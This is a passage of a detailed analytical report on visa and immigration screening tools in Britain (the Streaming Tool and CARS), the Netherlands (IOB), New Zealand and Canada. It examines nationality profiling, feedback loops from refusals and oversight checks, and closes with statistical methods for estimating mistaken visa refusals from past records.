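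The Home Office did not concede that the tool was unlawful. The lawyers' letter denied that it was discriminatory, and EIN's *Home Office suspends use of digital streaming tool for visa applications* quotes a government statement rejecting JCWI's allegations. But JCWI wrote that the decision "effectively concedes the claim" and called it the first successful British court challenge to an algorithmic decision system. Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* makes a similar claim, but says that the Home Office gave way before the case could be heard.

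JCWI stopped the tool, but no court ruled on any of the three arguments, so the case set no precedent about feedback loops or officers' reliance on risk ratings. The Home Office's decision to settle is not clear evidence of how a court would have ruled. Managers later told Neal's inspectors that the challenge had made them reconsider their approach, but also that the pandemic had reduced applications and made it a convenient time to replace the tool.

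### Four attributes, and the return of nationality

The first replacement was a manual checklist. Staff read each visit visa application and looked for four attributes:

- The applicant had travelled to the UK or Ireland, or lived in the European Economic Area or the Schengen area, in the past five years.
- The trip would cost the applicant no more than 10% of their stated annual income.
- The applicant, or whoever was paying for the trip, had been in work for the past two years.
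- The applicant planned to stay for less than a month.

An application with at least three of these was non-complex, and any other was complex.

The checklist did not include nationality, but nationality still affected who passed. An applicant planning a £2,000 trip needed an income of at least £20,000 to meet the cost test, an income that is much harder to earn in a poor country than in a rich one.

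Old refusals could also affect how a new application is classified. Suppose an applicant has a steady job and wants to stay for two weeks, but the trip would cost 12% of her income. She has two of the three attributes she needs. An officer refused her application three years ago. If the officer had approved it, she could have travelled to Britain and would now have the third attribute. Instead, her new application is classified as complex. The travel test is a reasonable way to reward good conduct, but refused applicants have had less opportunity to show it.

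Past travel is also limited evidence that a visitor will comply with a visa. In Tuckett's sample of 100 overstayers, seven had previously visited Britain and left as their visas required, and another seven had travelled in the Schengen area without incident. Judging how well past travel predicts compliance would require knowing how many visitors who went home on time had similar histories.

The nationality list returned to the routing policy on 30 October 2021, a year after the original deadline for the redesign. A new ministerial authorisation allowed officers to examine applications from listed nationalities more closely. According to Neal, a nationality could be listed because of how many of its people had claimed asylum in the UK or its refusals for deception. Officials considered both the number of those refusals and how the nationality compared with the global average. Ordinary refusals,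 such as those for low savings or weak family ties, no longer counted.

Neal does not say that the asylum figures cover only people who arrived on visas. If the list also counts other arrivals, visitors from a country could face closer scrutiny because their compatriots crossed the Channel in small boats, even if few of its visa holders claimed asylum. Officials said they updated the list twice a year, but the last two updates before the inspection were nine months apart.

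### How CARS sorts applications

The Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS) followed in November 2021. It began as a Microsoft Access database that looked up details from the application and compared them with stored criteria. Neither Neal nor Tuckett describes a model that learns from past cases, and CARS appears to be rule-based, like its predecessors.

| Tool | In use | Role of nationality | Refusals counted against a nationality |
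|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming Tool | 2015 to August 2020 | Listed nationalities were automatically red; for others it was one factor | All visa refusals |
| Manual checklist | From August 2020 | None directly until October 2021 | None directly until October 2021 |
| CARS | From November 2021 | A listed nationality can make a case complex in combination with other characteristics | Refusals for deception |

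Staff enter some of the data manually. At the time of Neal's inspection, they typed in the applicant's income, place of residence and employment, and converted foreign currencies into pounds. They had targets of 50 applications a day in Liverpool and 70 in Croydon. One staff member told the inspectors that they were not reading the information and were "just looking for trigger words".

CARS checks each application for an adverse immigration history, the positive attributes, and matches with its risk profiles. A profile might cover first-time travellers of one nationality who work for a particular employer, if intelligence staff had found such applicants submitting forged bank statements. A match means the application is treated as complex, and the profile may also include a suggested check, such as calling the bank.

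The risk profiles draw on refusals for deception and asylum claims by visa holders, but leave out overstaying because the exit data has gaps. According to Tuckett, however, CARS looks up each applicant's travel history in the exit-check system, so a departure the system failed to record could still affect that person's next application.

Leaving overstaying out of the profiles protects groups from being falsely accused of overstaying when departures go unrecorded. But it also excludes evidence in their favour, because the same data would show how many visitors went home.

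At the end of 2022, the Home Office gave Neal's inspectors 42 profiles. One sent applicants of four low-risk nationalities straight to the non-complex queue, although officials disputed that this was a risk profile. The other 41 classed applications as complex and covered 21 nationalities, each combined with another characteristic. By 2025, a senior manager put the number of profiles at over 200 for visit visas alone, with another 50 to 70 for sponsored students.

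The share of visit applications that CARS flagged appears to have fallen despite this growth. Of 6,280 visit applications that the Home Office received on 1 November 2022, CARS routed 42% as complex. Between January 2024 and June 2025 the share was 21.2%. One day may not be typical, but managers had told Neal's inspectors that they intended to be "bolder with the tool" and to treat more cases as non-complex. Each profile may also have become narrower as the number of profiles grew.

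Some early profiles were broad. One covered every applicant of a certain nationality who applied for a six-month visit visa at a certain application centre. The Home Office justified it by noting that around 6% of matching applicants had received visas and then claimed asylum. The inspectors expected further criteria to separate risky applicants from the rest. They also could not see how the profile would help, since it did not direct officers to make any particular check. The Home Office replied that sending the applications to higher-grade officers was itself extra scrutiny.

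The 6% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many matching applicants officers refused. If they refused 30% and the 6% covers all applicants, then about 8.6% of those who received visas claimed asylum. If it covers only visa holders, then between 4.2% and 34.2% of all matching applicants would have claimed asylum if all had received visas, depending on how many of the refused applicants would have done so. Officials would also need the rate for other applicants to know whether this group's rate was unusual.

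### Can CARS discover that a profile is wrong?

CARS does not refuse anyone, so officials can still see how some flagged applicants behave. The best figures are for sponsored students. Between March 2024 and April 2025, CARS routed 29,402 of their applications as complex. Officers approved 68.8% of these and refused 23%, and applicants withdrew most of the rest. With that many approvals, officials could detect a profile that greatly overestimated the risk of asylum claims.

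Junior officers handling visit visas told Neal's inspectors that they either approved an application or passed it to the higher grade. If that is still the practice, nearly all refusals come from cases that CARS routed as complex or that junior officers passed up. On the day in 2022 for which figures exist, junior officers had passed up 8.4% of all applications. Adding the more recent 21.2% that CARS routed as complex gives 29.6% of applications for the higher grade to decide. With an overall refusal rate of 19.9%, higher-grade officers would be refusing about two-thirds of their cases. If junior officers now pass up 20% of all applications, that share would be just under half. These estimates are rough because they combine different periods, but they suggest that many applicants whom CARS flags do receive visas.

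Some profiles may still have very few approvals, which the averages would hide. If officers refused nearly everyone who fit a profile, there would be hardly any evidence against it.

The department also reviews outcomes unevenly. Its harm teams look at visa holders who later claimed asylum or caused some other concern, ask whether the officer should have refused them, and can suggest new profiles based on what they find. Neal and Tuckett describe no team that looks for signs of mistaken refusals. Monthly meetings are supposed to consider checks that found no problem as well as those that did. This could help correct a profile if staff made and recorded those checks consistently.

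Neal's inspectors found that, for one nationality with its own risk profiles, staff had stopped making the prescribed checks before an officer saw the application, because these created too much work. Instead, the officer made a provisional decision first. Applications the officer wanted to approve then went for checks, but the officer could refuse an application without any. A senior manager had approved this departure from the published policy.

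This practice may have caught some mistaken approvals, but it removed a chance to catch mistaken refusals. Suppose an officer doubts 100 bank statements and refuses all 100 applicants, although 60 are genuine. Calls to the banks would have identified the genuine statements that the banks could verify. This evidence was missing because of a choice about workload, not because refusing a visa made it impossible to collect.

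### Does CARS count its own results as evidence?

Asylum claims are the safer of the two data sources in this respect, because visa officers do not create them by refusing people. Consider 1,000 applicants who match the 6% profile, of whom 60 would claim asylum if admitted. If officers refused 124 applicants at random, the rate of asylum claims among the remaining 876 would still be about 6%. If officers instead correctly identified half of the 60 and wrongly suspected 10% of the other 940, they would also refuse 124, but the rate among approved applicants would fall to 3.4%. More refusals do not make the group look worse in either case.

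However, the rate does not show how the extra scrutiny harmed applicants. In the second case, 94 of the 124 refused applicants would never have claimed asylum. Officials also would not know why the rate had fallen to 3.4%. They might conclude that the profile was working and should stay, or that the risk had declined and they could drop the profile.

Refusals for deception are more open to feedback, because a profile sends applications to better-trained officers and may prompt document checks that other applications do not receive. Any deception those officers find then helps to justify both the profile and the nationality's place on the list. In one week, staff in Croydon found 80 to 100 forgeries among applications that CARS had sent for checks, notably more than before CARS. Neal counts this in the tool's favour, and it is good evidence that the checks catch forgeries. It does not show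 that the profiles picked the right people, because that would require the number of applications checked and a comparison with applications that CARS did not select.

The nationality list adds to the problem because officials may build a nationality-based profile only for a listed nationality. People from other countries face fewer targeted checks, so deception among them is less likely to enter the statistics used to decide which nationalities are listed. Asylum claims can break this circle because they can put a new nationality on the list without closer checks by visa officers, and random document checks would also break it.

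The remaining feedback loop is weaker than the one JCWI challenged, but its strength is unknown because the published figures do not show how often officers checked applicants inside and outside each profile, or what they found.

An applicant's past refusals can also lead to closer scrutiny separately from the profiles. When Neal's team inspected the system, officers had to consult a manager before deciding an application from anyone the Home Office had refused in the previous two years. The manager might correct an earlier mistake or treat the refusal as a reason for suspicion.

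### The case for CARS

The Home Office's first argument is efficiency, and it is a strong one. CARS routed about 3.33 million visit applications as non-complex in the 18 months to June 2025. Deciding them all would take about 58,000 working days at the midpoint of the junior officers' daily targets, or about 117,000 at the midpoint of the higher grade's. The inspectors whose findings appear in Tuckett's report agreed that CARS contributed to efficiency. Officers can also use the time saved on straightforward cases for difficult ones, where a phone call might prevent a mistaken refusal.

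This benefit does not require nationality-based profiles, though. The 2020 checklist also sorted applications, and the Home Office would need to show how much better the profiles perform. Neal's inspectors found that CARS had correctly routed 96 of 100 sampled applications. That finding measures whether staff and software applied the criteria properly, not whether the applications CARS classified as complex were riskier.

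The tool's accuracy was in dispute even in this narrower sense. Some officers complained that the staff who entered the data were making more mistakes, and one had "no faith" in the results. Profiles based on location relied on finding place names in the application form. One covered anyone born in a region of tens of thousands of square kilometres, and the inspectors doubted that the tool listed every town there and every possible spelling. Two applicants from the same village could therefore receive different treatment if they spelled its name differently.

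Managers also maintain that CARS does not make decisions, and that officers judge each application on its merits. Neal's inspectors were fully satisfied in 81 of 100 sampled cases that the routing had not influenced the decision. In the other 19, officers had written that they had taken the routing into account, but they explained that this was a standard phrase used to confirm that an officer of the right grade had handled the case. The officers the inspectors watched did not seem to consult the CARS result. One manager contrasted CARS with the Streaming Tool, under which "red was refuse and green was issue".

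Case notes and observation are limited evidence about bias, since officers may be more careful when they know an inspector is watching, and people often do not notice what has influenced them. There were signs that the profiles affected officers' thinking. Junior officers said they used their knowledge of the risk indicators to decide which cases to escalate. One manager wanted officers to see why CARS had flagged a case so that they could make an informed decision. That aim is reasonable but hard to reconcile with the claim that the routing plays no part in the decision.

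Routing affects how long applicants wait, even when it does not change the decision. Of the visit applications received on 1 November 2022, officers decided 92% of non-complex cases within 15 working days, but only 50% of complex cases and 30% of those that junior officers had escalated. All standard applicants had paid the same fee. An applicant whose visa arrives late may miss the wedding or conference they needed it for.

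Some of the clearest breaches of policy in Neal's report happened outside CARS. One office kept a shared digital notebook that the inspectors considered a set of unofficial risk profiles, parts of which used protected characteristics without any equality assessment. In one office, staff had to refer first-time travellers from Africa to a senior caseworker, and the inspectors could not establish a legal basis for this. Staff also sent applications from certain visa centres to the higher grade even when they were rated non-complex. A better central tool would not have prevented these practices, and records of which cases CARS flagged would not fully explain who received extra scrutiny.

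### Authorisation and review

The Home Office relies on ministerial authorisation for its use of nationality. An authorisation makes it lawful to treat nationalities differently within its terms, but does not show that a profile is accurate. One manager called the process "legally bulletproof". Neal was more cautious, but concluded that on balance the Home Office was meeting its equality duties. The written assessments behind the profiles were generally very good, although five of the ten that his inspectors read closely cited Wikipedia for statistics. Neal criticised managers who seemed to believe that having an equality assessment was enough to show compliance.

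Regular review is the safeguard most relevant to self-confirming refusals, and it was unreliable in 2022. Of 45 profiles whose review dates the inspectors examined, 19 were up to date, 13 were overdue and 13 had no date for the next review. The overdue profiles were late by an average of 47.5 weeks. CARS generally treated people in a certain age group as non-complex, but two of its profiles treated being in that group as a sign of risk. The Home Office explained that a low-risk age group could contain a high-risk subset from one country. That may be true, but the published policy did not mention the general rule.

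Tuckett's report describes a more orderly system, in which a senior civil servant authorises each profile and officials review it within six months and then at least once a year. Every profile the inspectors received had a clear rationale and a detailed equality assessment. But frequent reviews will not correct a profile if they use the same asylum claims and deception refusals that led to its creation. To test a profile, reviewers would need to compare the results of similar checks on people who fit it and people who do not.

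The inspectors were mostly concerned about risks that CARS might miss. Neal recommended that the tool reflect the full range of known immigration risks, and reported that managers had rejected one proposed profile as too narrow despite what intelligence staff considered strong evidence. In his five recommendations, he did not ask the Home Office to estimate how many refusals in the complex stream were mistaken. The inspection in Tuckett's report likewise focused on preventing overstaying. David Bolt, who led it, added that routing does affect how much scrutiny an applicant receives and that secrecy about the profiles will inevitably make some people distrust them.

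Bolt therefore called for somewhat more transparency, but accepted that the Home Office must avoid helping applicants to evade legitimate controls. Publishing the exact criteria of a profile about forged bank statements could show a forger what to change. There is much less risk in publishing how many applications each type of profile flags, how many of those applicants officers check and refuse, and how many of the rest later claim asylum. The use of nationality is also spreading to other visas. In July 2025 a minister signed an authorisation covering Skilled Worker visas, and at the time of the inspection the Home Office was considering whether to use CARS to apply it.

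## Screening tools in the Netherlands, New Zealand and Canada

Like the Home Office, the Dutch foreign ministry sorts visa applications with rules that combine nationality with other characteristics. New Zealand's immigration agency tried to rank people already in the country by the harm they might do. Canada's immigration department lets software approve part of a visitor visa application but never refuse an application. The tools use different labels, so their operators can discover different mistakes.

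### How the Dutch system chooses a track

Informatie Ondersteund Beslissen (IOB), or "information-supported decision-making", is a Dutch system that advises officers how closely to examine an application for a short-stay Schengen visa. According to *Ethnic Profiling*, a 2023 investigation by Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper NRC, the foreign ministry had used it since 2015 to score millions of applicants without the public's knowledge.

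The Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken explained the system a few months later in *Informatie Ondersteund Beslissen* (2023). IOB first looks for the applicant, the sponsor and any employer in a database of earlier applications and other agencies' records, which may show a past overstay, an asylum claim or forged papers. It then compares the application with profiles drawn from past cases. A profile combines at least three of seven characteristics: purpose of travel, nationality, age group, sex, place of application, marital status and occupation. It must include a detail of the application, so purpose, nationality and sex would be enough, but age, sex and nationality alone would not. Lighthouse Reports gives the examples of Surinamese men aged 26 to 40 applying in Paramaribo and unmarried Nepalese men of about 35 to 40 seeking tourist visas.

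Matches add up to a score, in which information about the individual always outweighs a profile. The score determines whether an application goes on the fast, regular or intensive track. Most go on the fast track and a small share on the intensive one. Applicants go on the regular track if the ministry has no information about them and they fit no profile, so some records and profiles must count in an applicant's favour.

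IOB uses a decision tree of simple if-then rules, which officials wrote and which does not learn by itself. The tree determines whether there are enough grounds to turn a group of past applications into a profile. It is less clear what the profiles predict. Officially, a track is an estimate of how much work an application needs, which nobody can later check against a traveller's conduct. The ministry says the profiles draw on all earlier applications and on other agencies' data, but does not specify which past results make a group look risky. If ordinary refusals are among them, IOB has the feedback problem that JCWI alleged in Britain.

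The ministry keeps data for up to five years and each profile for no more than a month, so profiles can take in new evidence quickly. But if refusals count toward the profiles, a single mistaken refusal could contribute to about 60 monthly versions before its record expired.

### Why the gap in refusals proves so little

Lighthouse Reports found that in March 2023 the refusal rate was 33% on the intensive track and 3.5% on the normal one. Critics and defenders of IOB can both cite this ninefold gap because, as with the red and green ratings in Britain, it could come from accurate sorting or from suspicion that the warning itself creates. The gap also does not show how many of the refusals were mistaken, because the refused applicants never travelled.

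The 33% refusal rate also combines people on the intensive track for different reasons. Some have a forged document or an overstay on their own record, while others only resemble past applicants. If these groups were equally large and officers refused 60% of the first, they would have refused 6% of the second. The profiles would then explain little of the gap, but they would explain much more if officers refused 33% of each group. Separate refusal rates would distinguish these cases, but they would not show which refusals were mistaken.

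The ministry argues that closer examination can help applicants. An officer may interview someone whose file is incomplete and then approve the visa instead of refusing it. The figures do not rule this out, since officers might have refused 40% of the same people after a quicker review. The figures do show that officers do not automatically refuse applicants on the intensive track.

According to its register entry, *Information Supported Decision*, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs compares officers' decisions with the advice to guard against their following it blindly. This check could expose an office that refused everyone on the intensive track. But officers will agree with the advice more often if it is good, and also if it sways them. Hiding the track from officers in a random share of cases would separate these two effects, as hiding the ratings would have done for the British Streaming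 Tool.

### The data protection officer's advice and the ministry's defence

The ministry's data protection officer, who checks that it uses personal data lawfully, opposed IOB in a memo of 12 March 2021, according to Privacy Management Partners, a consultancy the ministry asked for a second opinion. From mid-2022 the officer pressed the ministry to "immediately stop profiling visa applicants" partly by nationality, and to stop treating them unequally as a result. Dutch News' *Privacy watchdog summons for foreign minister over visa profiling* names the officer as Niels Westerlaken and reports his finding that 17% of applications from Surinamese men in 2022 went on the intensive track. After the press investigation, the national data protection authority summoned the foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, to explain the system.

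The Dutch government gives its fullest defence in Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2023), a set of written answers to the lower house of parliament. Several parties had invoked the childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly labelled thousands of parents as fraudsters and treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. The government replied that visas are different because European law requires them only from some nationalities. The ministry saw no reason to stop using the profiles. A previous data protection officer had agreed that they were lawful, and the ministry had then consulted outside experts, including the state's lawyer, who concluded that using nationality was necessary and proportionate.

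The legal argument explains why the ministry needs to know an applicant's nationality, but it does not establish that Surinamese tourists overstay more often than other people who need a visa. Some of the outside advice also left open whether the system was biased. Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz (D66) aan de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2024) quotes Privacy Management Partners as saying that it could not tell without a statistical validation study. The consultancy considered the process fair under data protection law only if the system proved to be unbiased.

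The government also warned that without IOB, decisions would take longer, fraud and illegal migration could increase, and staff would have to pick a sample of applications for closer examination. If staff chose that sample at random, however, they could learn whether close examination finds problems as often among people who fit no profile as among those who do.

IOB is still in use. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs last changed its listing in the Dutch algorithm register on 23 February 2026. In the English version, the system's name is now "Information Supported Processing"; in the March 2025 entry it was "Information Supported Decision Making". The new name fits the ministry's claim that IOB affects how officers handle an application, not what they decide. The listing's summary mentions no change of method, and the March 2025 entry described the same matching against records and profiles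 as in 2023. IOB's official category has also changed, from a high-risk AI system in a minister's letter to the Tweede Kamer to "impactful algorithms" in the register. These changes provide no new information about mistaken refusals.

### New Zealand's model of harm

The New Zealand pilot concerned people who had already overstayed. In April 2018, the public broadcaster RNZ reported in *Immigration NZ using data system to predict likely troublemakers* that officials had been modelling which groups of overstayers were most likely to commit crimes or leave hospital bills unpaid. Alistair Murray, a compliance manager at Immigration New Zealand, said the aim was to build a profile from past cases and deport people who fitted it before they could do similar harm. His team also looked at who kept applying for visas after being refused and who attracted allegations of fraud.

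The immigration minister, Iain Lees-Galloway, learned of the pilot from the broadcaster. He defended the use of data to set priorities, then suspended the work within days. In RNZ's *Immigration Minister puts controversial profiling programme on hold* (2018), he insisted that it was not a predictive tool but "a spreadsheet that they put some information into". He said the criteria included age, gender, the number of visa applications, past visa fraud and criminal activity. Officials had assured him, he said, that race and nationality were not used.

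Official documents released that July contradicted part of this account. According to RNZ's *Immigration dumps controversial deportation analytical tool* (2018), one pilot had targeted Indian students. A regional enforcement team also ranked cases each week using a points table that included the criterion "whether the suspect is Indian". The spreadsheet itself included profiles such as a male student with low attendance at a private college. The documents described an "ambition" to make the harm model predictive. People had therefore put together the existing scores and profiles, and the model that could forecast long-term harm was still a plan.

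Immigration New Zealand said the Privacy Commissioner had noted that the tool was not used for racial profiling. The statement may be true of the spreadsheet, if the commissioner considered it separately from the points table, but is hard to reconcile with the table, which awarded points for being Indian.

### What the harm model could have learned

The pilot's data came from people who had lived in New Zealand, so officials could see some of their conduct, but they could easily misread it. Murray spoke of finding out "who's incurring all the hospital debt", but a large group can owe most of the debt even if few of its members owe anything. Suppose 60 of 3,000 overstayers in one group have unpaid bills, and 20 of 200 in another. The first group has three-quarters of the debtors, but only 2% of its members have unpaid bills, compared with 10% of the second group. Deporting people for belonging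 to the first group would mean deporting 49 people without unpaid bills for every one with them.

Another reason repeated failed visa applications are a poor measure of harm is that they depend on officers' decisions as well as the applicant's persistence. Another profile in the spreadsheet covered men who applied for a partnership visa after an earlier refusal. A mistaken refusal could therefore help put someone on a list for early deportation.

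Murray talked about what a person might do over the next five to ten years. Once officials deport that person, they cannot check the forecast by seeing whether she commits a crime in New Zealand in that time. A visa officer likewise cannot learn whether a refused visitor would have gone home.

The minister defended the pilot by saying that enforcement teams have to start somewhere. RNZ's *Deportation modelling 'bringing back the dawn raids'* (2018) reports fears that the pilot would unfairly target Pacific people. It also reports the minister's point that all of the country's 11,000 overstayers were liable for deportation. This is a good argument for setting priorities, and putting people with serious convictions first relies on something they have done. But it is a weaker argument for acting on what other people of the same age and sex have done, especially when some overstayers might otherwise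 have been allowed to apply again and regularise their stay.

The evidence that the pilot worked is also weak. Deportations rose from 564 in 2016 to 827 in 2017, but the agency could not attribute any significant change to the pilot. Even if the pilot had caused the increase, that would not have shown that the right people were deported.

### Why the pilot stopped

Lees-Galloway suspended the pilot so that officials could check whether they were using the data lawfully, and said he did not believe they had taken legal advice before starting. RNZ's *Privacy Commissioner wants details of immigration data analysis* (2018) reports that the Privacy Commissioner had not known about the pilot either. By July the agency had confirmed that the pilot and the spreadsheet were no longer in use.

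The agency's own account puts less weight on public criticism. In data.govt.nz's *Algorithm assessment agency submissions June July 2018* (2018), the responsible ministry says that only one part of the project was completed, because staff had moved to another problem. Both accounts could be true, since the media reports could have ended a project that had already stalled. No court ruled on the project. Immigration New Zealand has used a different method, the National Prioritisation Process, since February 2019, but refused to disclose its criteria, according to RNZ's *How Immigration NZ helped Ministry of Health to prioritise action* (2022).

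New Zealand's visa triage is a separate system that continued after the scandal. Stats NZ's *Algorithm assessment report* (2018) describes software that gives every temporary visa application a risk rating, which guides how much an officer verifies. Experts approve the rules, but many come from statistical models of past decisions, and most of the modelled rules identify low-risk applicants. A manager said in RNZ's *'Like swimming in crocodile waters'* that staff also feed in the overstaying and asylum rates of particular nationalities. In 2018 the immigration agency was considering automatic approval for low-risk applications, while officers would still decide the rest. Canada began to automate part of its approvals that year.

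### Canada's approve-only design

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, started with two models for online visitor visa applications from China and India. In January 2022 it updated both and added a third for all other countries, according to its briefing note for the minister, *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026).

*Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Nalbandian, 2021) describes the original process, partly from interviews with officials. Rules written by experienced officers first pick out complex applications, such as those with signs of criminality or a missing consent letter for a child. Rules produced by machine learning then sort the rest into three tiers. In Tier 1, which includes applicants with a good record of earlier travel, the tool approves eligibility, meaning the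 applicant meets the requirements for the visa. An officer still checks admissibility, which covers matters such as security and criminal history, and makes the final decision. In Tiers 2 and 3, an officer makes all of these decisions.

Unlike the Dutch system, this one includes rules that software found in data. The rules do not change by themselves. People review them before use and control any updates, according to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*. Other Canadian tools are simpler. IRCC's table of its systems, *Uses of technology across the department*, lists only officer-written rules for sorting study permits and for the electronic travel authorisation, although the travel authorisation system can give some applicants final approval with no officer involved.

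The model estimates how likely an officer is to approve a similar file. Nalbandian reports that IRCC trained it on applications approved between 2015 and 2017, though a model normally also needs refused applications to estimate the chance of approval. Either way, the label is the officer's decision, so the model avoids the selective labels problem only because it doesn't try to predict the visitor's later conduct. If officers wrongly refused a certain kind of applicant in 2016, the data record those refusals as correct answers.

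### What approve-only automation prevents and what it keeps

The design removes one serious danger, because a software error alone cannot cause a refusal. IRCC says that none of its tools can even recommend one. The tool's mistakes are also relatively easy to discover. If it approves the eligibility of someone who later breaches the terms of their stay, the department can find out because it monitors the conduct of people it admits.

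Applicants whom the tool does not approve can still get a visa from an officer. IRCC says that officers approve most of the applications that a similar tool, used for visitors already in Canada, does not approve. But these applicants have to wait for a full review by officers who may apply the same standards as before. Suppose officers used to approve 98% of applicants with steady jobs from group A and 90% of similar applicants from group B, although 97% of each group would comply. IRCC then automates approval for any type of applicant whom officers approved at least 95% of the time. Although the tool refuses no one, eligibility refusals fall from 2% to zero in group A and stay at 10% in group B, so the gap between the groups grows from 8 to 10 percentage points. At least seven in ten of the refusals in group B are mistaken, because only 3% of the group would not comply.

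Automatic approvals do not reveal those mistakes, because the tool approves people whom officers would almost certainly have approved anyway and so adds no evidence about the kinds of people officers refuse. Group B could still benefit if the department let officers spend the time saved on group A reading group B's files more carefully.

The rule against automated refusals also does not stop IRCC from using software to help decide whom to suspect. Since 2023 it has used a separate machine-learning tool, the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, to find patterns in cases where officers confirmed an attempt to misuse the system, for example with forged documents. IRCC uses those patterns to choose new applications for extra verification, but does not give the tool's output directly to the officers who decide those applications. As with the British profiles, the patterns will partly reflect where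 officers looked for fraud before.

### A blind test, but only of approvals

IRCC's pilot had a better check than the Dutch or British systems. Each day, officers decided 10% of Tier 1 applications without knowing that the tool had found them eligible, so its finding could not influence them. According to Nalbandian, the officers agreed with the tool 99% of the time from the launch in 2018 until February 2020.

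The test shows that the tool approves people whom officers would approve. It does not show whether those people went home on time, and it cannot detect applications that belonged in Tier 1 but were not placed there. Suppose the tool approves 400 of 1,000 applications and officers would have agreed with 396 of those approvals. Officers review the other 600 and approve 420. Those 420 people had to wait for a review before being approved, but the agreement rate is still 99%. A tool that approved only the 100 safest applications might have a higher agreement rate and make more people wait.

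The blind test also does not measure how officers treat the applications that the tool leaves to them. IRCC teaches officers that a lack of automatic approval is no reason to refuse. Still, an officer who receives a file without an approval can guess that the tool probably did not classify it as routine. In the example, only 40 of the 640 files that officers would see without an approval would be Tier 1 cases in the blind test. IRCC could test whether this affects officers' decisions by mixing more Tier 1 files into the queue, or by giving some officers a queue that the tool had not sorted.

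The blind sample will be more valuable if IRCC retrains the model. Officers make no independent eligibility decision on the other nine-tenths of Tier 1, so a new model trained on all Tier 1 approvals as if they were officers' decisions would partly learn the old model's decisions.

### Reviews and recent criticism

Before the launch, the National Research Council of Canada reviewed the method and called it "excellent". Nalbandian objects that the council is a government body, so the government was in effect assessing itself. The review also came more than three years before the model for the rest of the world. The catalogue page for IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022), which includes the review, says the review does not cover everything in the government's later directive on automated decisions.

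The impact assessment is a questionnaire that departments use to rate the possible effects of an automated system and decide on safeguards. University of Toronto researchers compared IRCC's answers with thousands of posts by applicants on Reddit. Jagannathan reports in *Canada says a human always decides your visa* that the department rated the effects as moderate at most and reversible, while applicants described delays that had disrupted weddings, pregnancies and job offers. People who post about their visas are not a representative sample, and they usually cannot tell whether the tool or a backlog caused the delay. But a visa that arrives after the wedding does not undo the harm, so the posts are a fair reason to question the "reversible" rating.

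Lawyers told Jagannathan that applicants have no formal way to contest how the system sorted them, and cannot easily tell from the records they can request whether it played a part. One lawyer, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, cited internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary residence application. She believes that officers look for reasons to refuse once a file is flagged as high-risk, but she had seen the language of risk indicators in only a handful of the thousands of cases she had reviewed. That is weak support for her claim, although officers might not write down what influenced them. IRCC replied that its tools are mainly rules-based, that officers assess everyone consistently whatever their country of origin, and that refused applicants receive written reasons.

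There is firmer evidence that officers' past decisions can be a bad standard. In 2022 a parliamentary committee examined study permit approval rates among French-speaking Africans, which had fallen to 27%, and concluded that racial bias was a factor. Study permits go through a different tool, which does not approve applications, so the visitor visa model did not cause the low rates. But a model trained to predict those officers' approvals would have learned to send more French-speaking Africans to the slower queue. According to Jagannathan, no comparable independent review has examined whether the visitor visa triage produces similarly uneven results.

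## Estimating the errors in refusals from existing records

None of the checks that Britain, the Netherlands and Canada run on their visa tools estimates how many refusals are mistaken. Statisticians have several ways to try to estimate this from past records, without approving anyone new. The records don't show what refused applicants would have done, so each method relies on an assumption about how officers decided. Some assume that refused applicants would have behaved like approved applicants with similar files. Others use differences between officers, since one officer might have approved an applicant whom another refused.

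### Filling in outcomes from similar approved applicants

The simplest method is to fit a model that predicts breaches among approved applicants and then apply it to the refused ones. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) calls this extrapolation. Lenders use it as one form of reject inference.

Consider again the 1,000 applicants of whom officers approved 800, and suppose that savings are the only feature on file.

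| | Applicants | Approved | Breaches among the approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| High savings | 600 | 600 | 20 |
| Low savings | 400 | 200 | 20 |

One in ten of the approved applicants with low savings breached, so the method predicts 20 breaches among the 200 whom officers refused, which implies that the other 180 refusals were mistaken. The estimated total is then 60 breaches, or 6% of applicants. Reweighting gives the same total, because each approved applicant with low savings counts as two people.

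Real files contain dozens of features, and neither a model of breaches nor a model of officers' decisions will be exactly right. Doubly robust estimation combines the two. If m(X) is the predicted chance of a breach and e(X) the estimated chance of approval, the breach rate is the average over all applicants of

m(X) + D × (Y − m(X)) / e(X)

The second term corrects the prediction using approved applicants, and gives most weight to those who were least likely to get a visa. Suppose a crude model predicts a 5% breach rate for everybody, or 50 breaches in total. It predicts 10 breaches among the 200 approved applicants with low savings, but there were 20. Officers approved half of all applicants with low savings, so the correction is 10 divided by 0.5, or 20 more breaches. The model predicts 30 breaches among approved applicants with high savings, but there were 20, so the correction is 10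 fewer. The result is 50 + 20 − 10 = 60, as before. The estimate would also be 60 if the model of breaches were right and the approval rates wrong, because the model would have no average error to correct.

All these calculations assume that officers used no information missing from the records. If officers had phoned employers and refused the 200 people whose employers sounded doubtful, perhaps 60 of those 200 would have breached. The true total would then be 100, but every method described so far would still give 60. A doubly robust estimate needs only one of its two models to be correct, but both models use only recorded features, so it can't correct this error.

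Visa decisions often fail this condition. Applicants for American visitor visas generally attend an interview at an embassy or consulate, as the Migration Policy Institute explains, and an officer can notice things there that are never entered in a database. Satzewich (2014) describes how Canadian visa officers investigate some applications more closely than others. He attributes this more to administrative pressures than to officers' racism, although the uneven scrutiny puts applicants from some countries at a disadvantage. According to *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, such assumptions are also hard to justify for cardiac arrest patients, because doctors may rely on unrecorded signs at the bedside.

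These methods are likely to overestimate the number of mistaken refusals. Most approved visitors comply, so the methods will nearly always produce an estimate that most refused applicants would have complied too. If officers have any skill that the file does not capture, that estimate will be too high. A critic of the visa office should therefore not present the 90% in this example as a finding.

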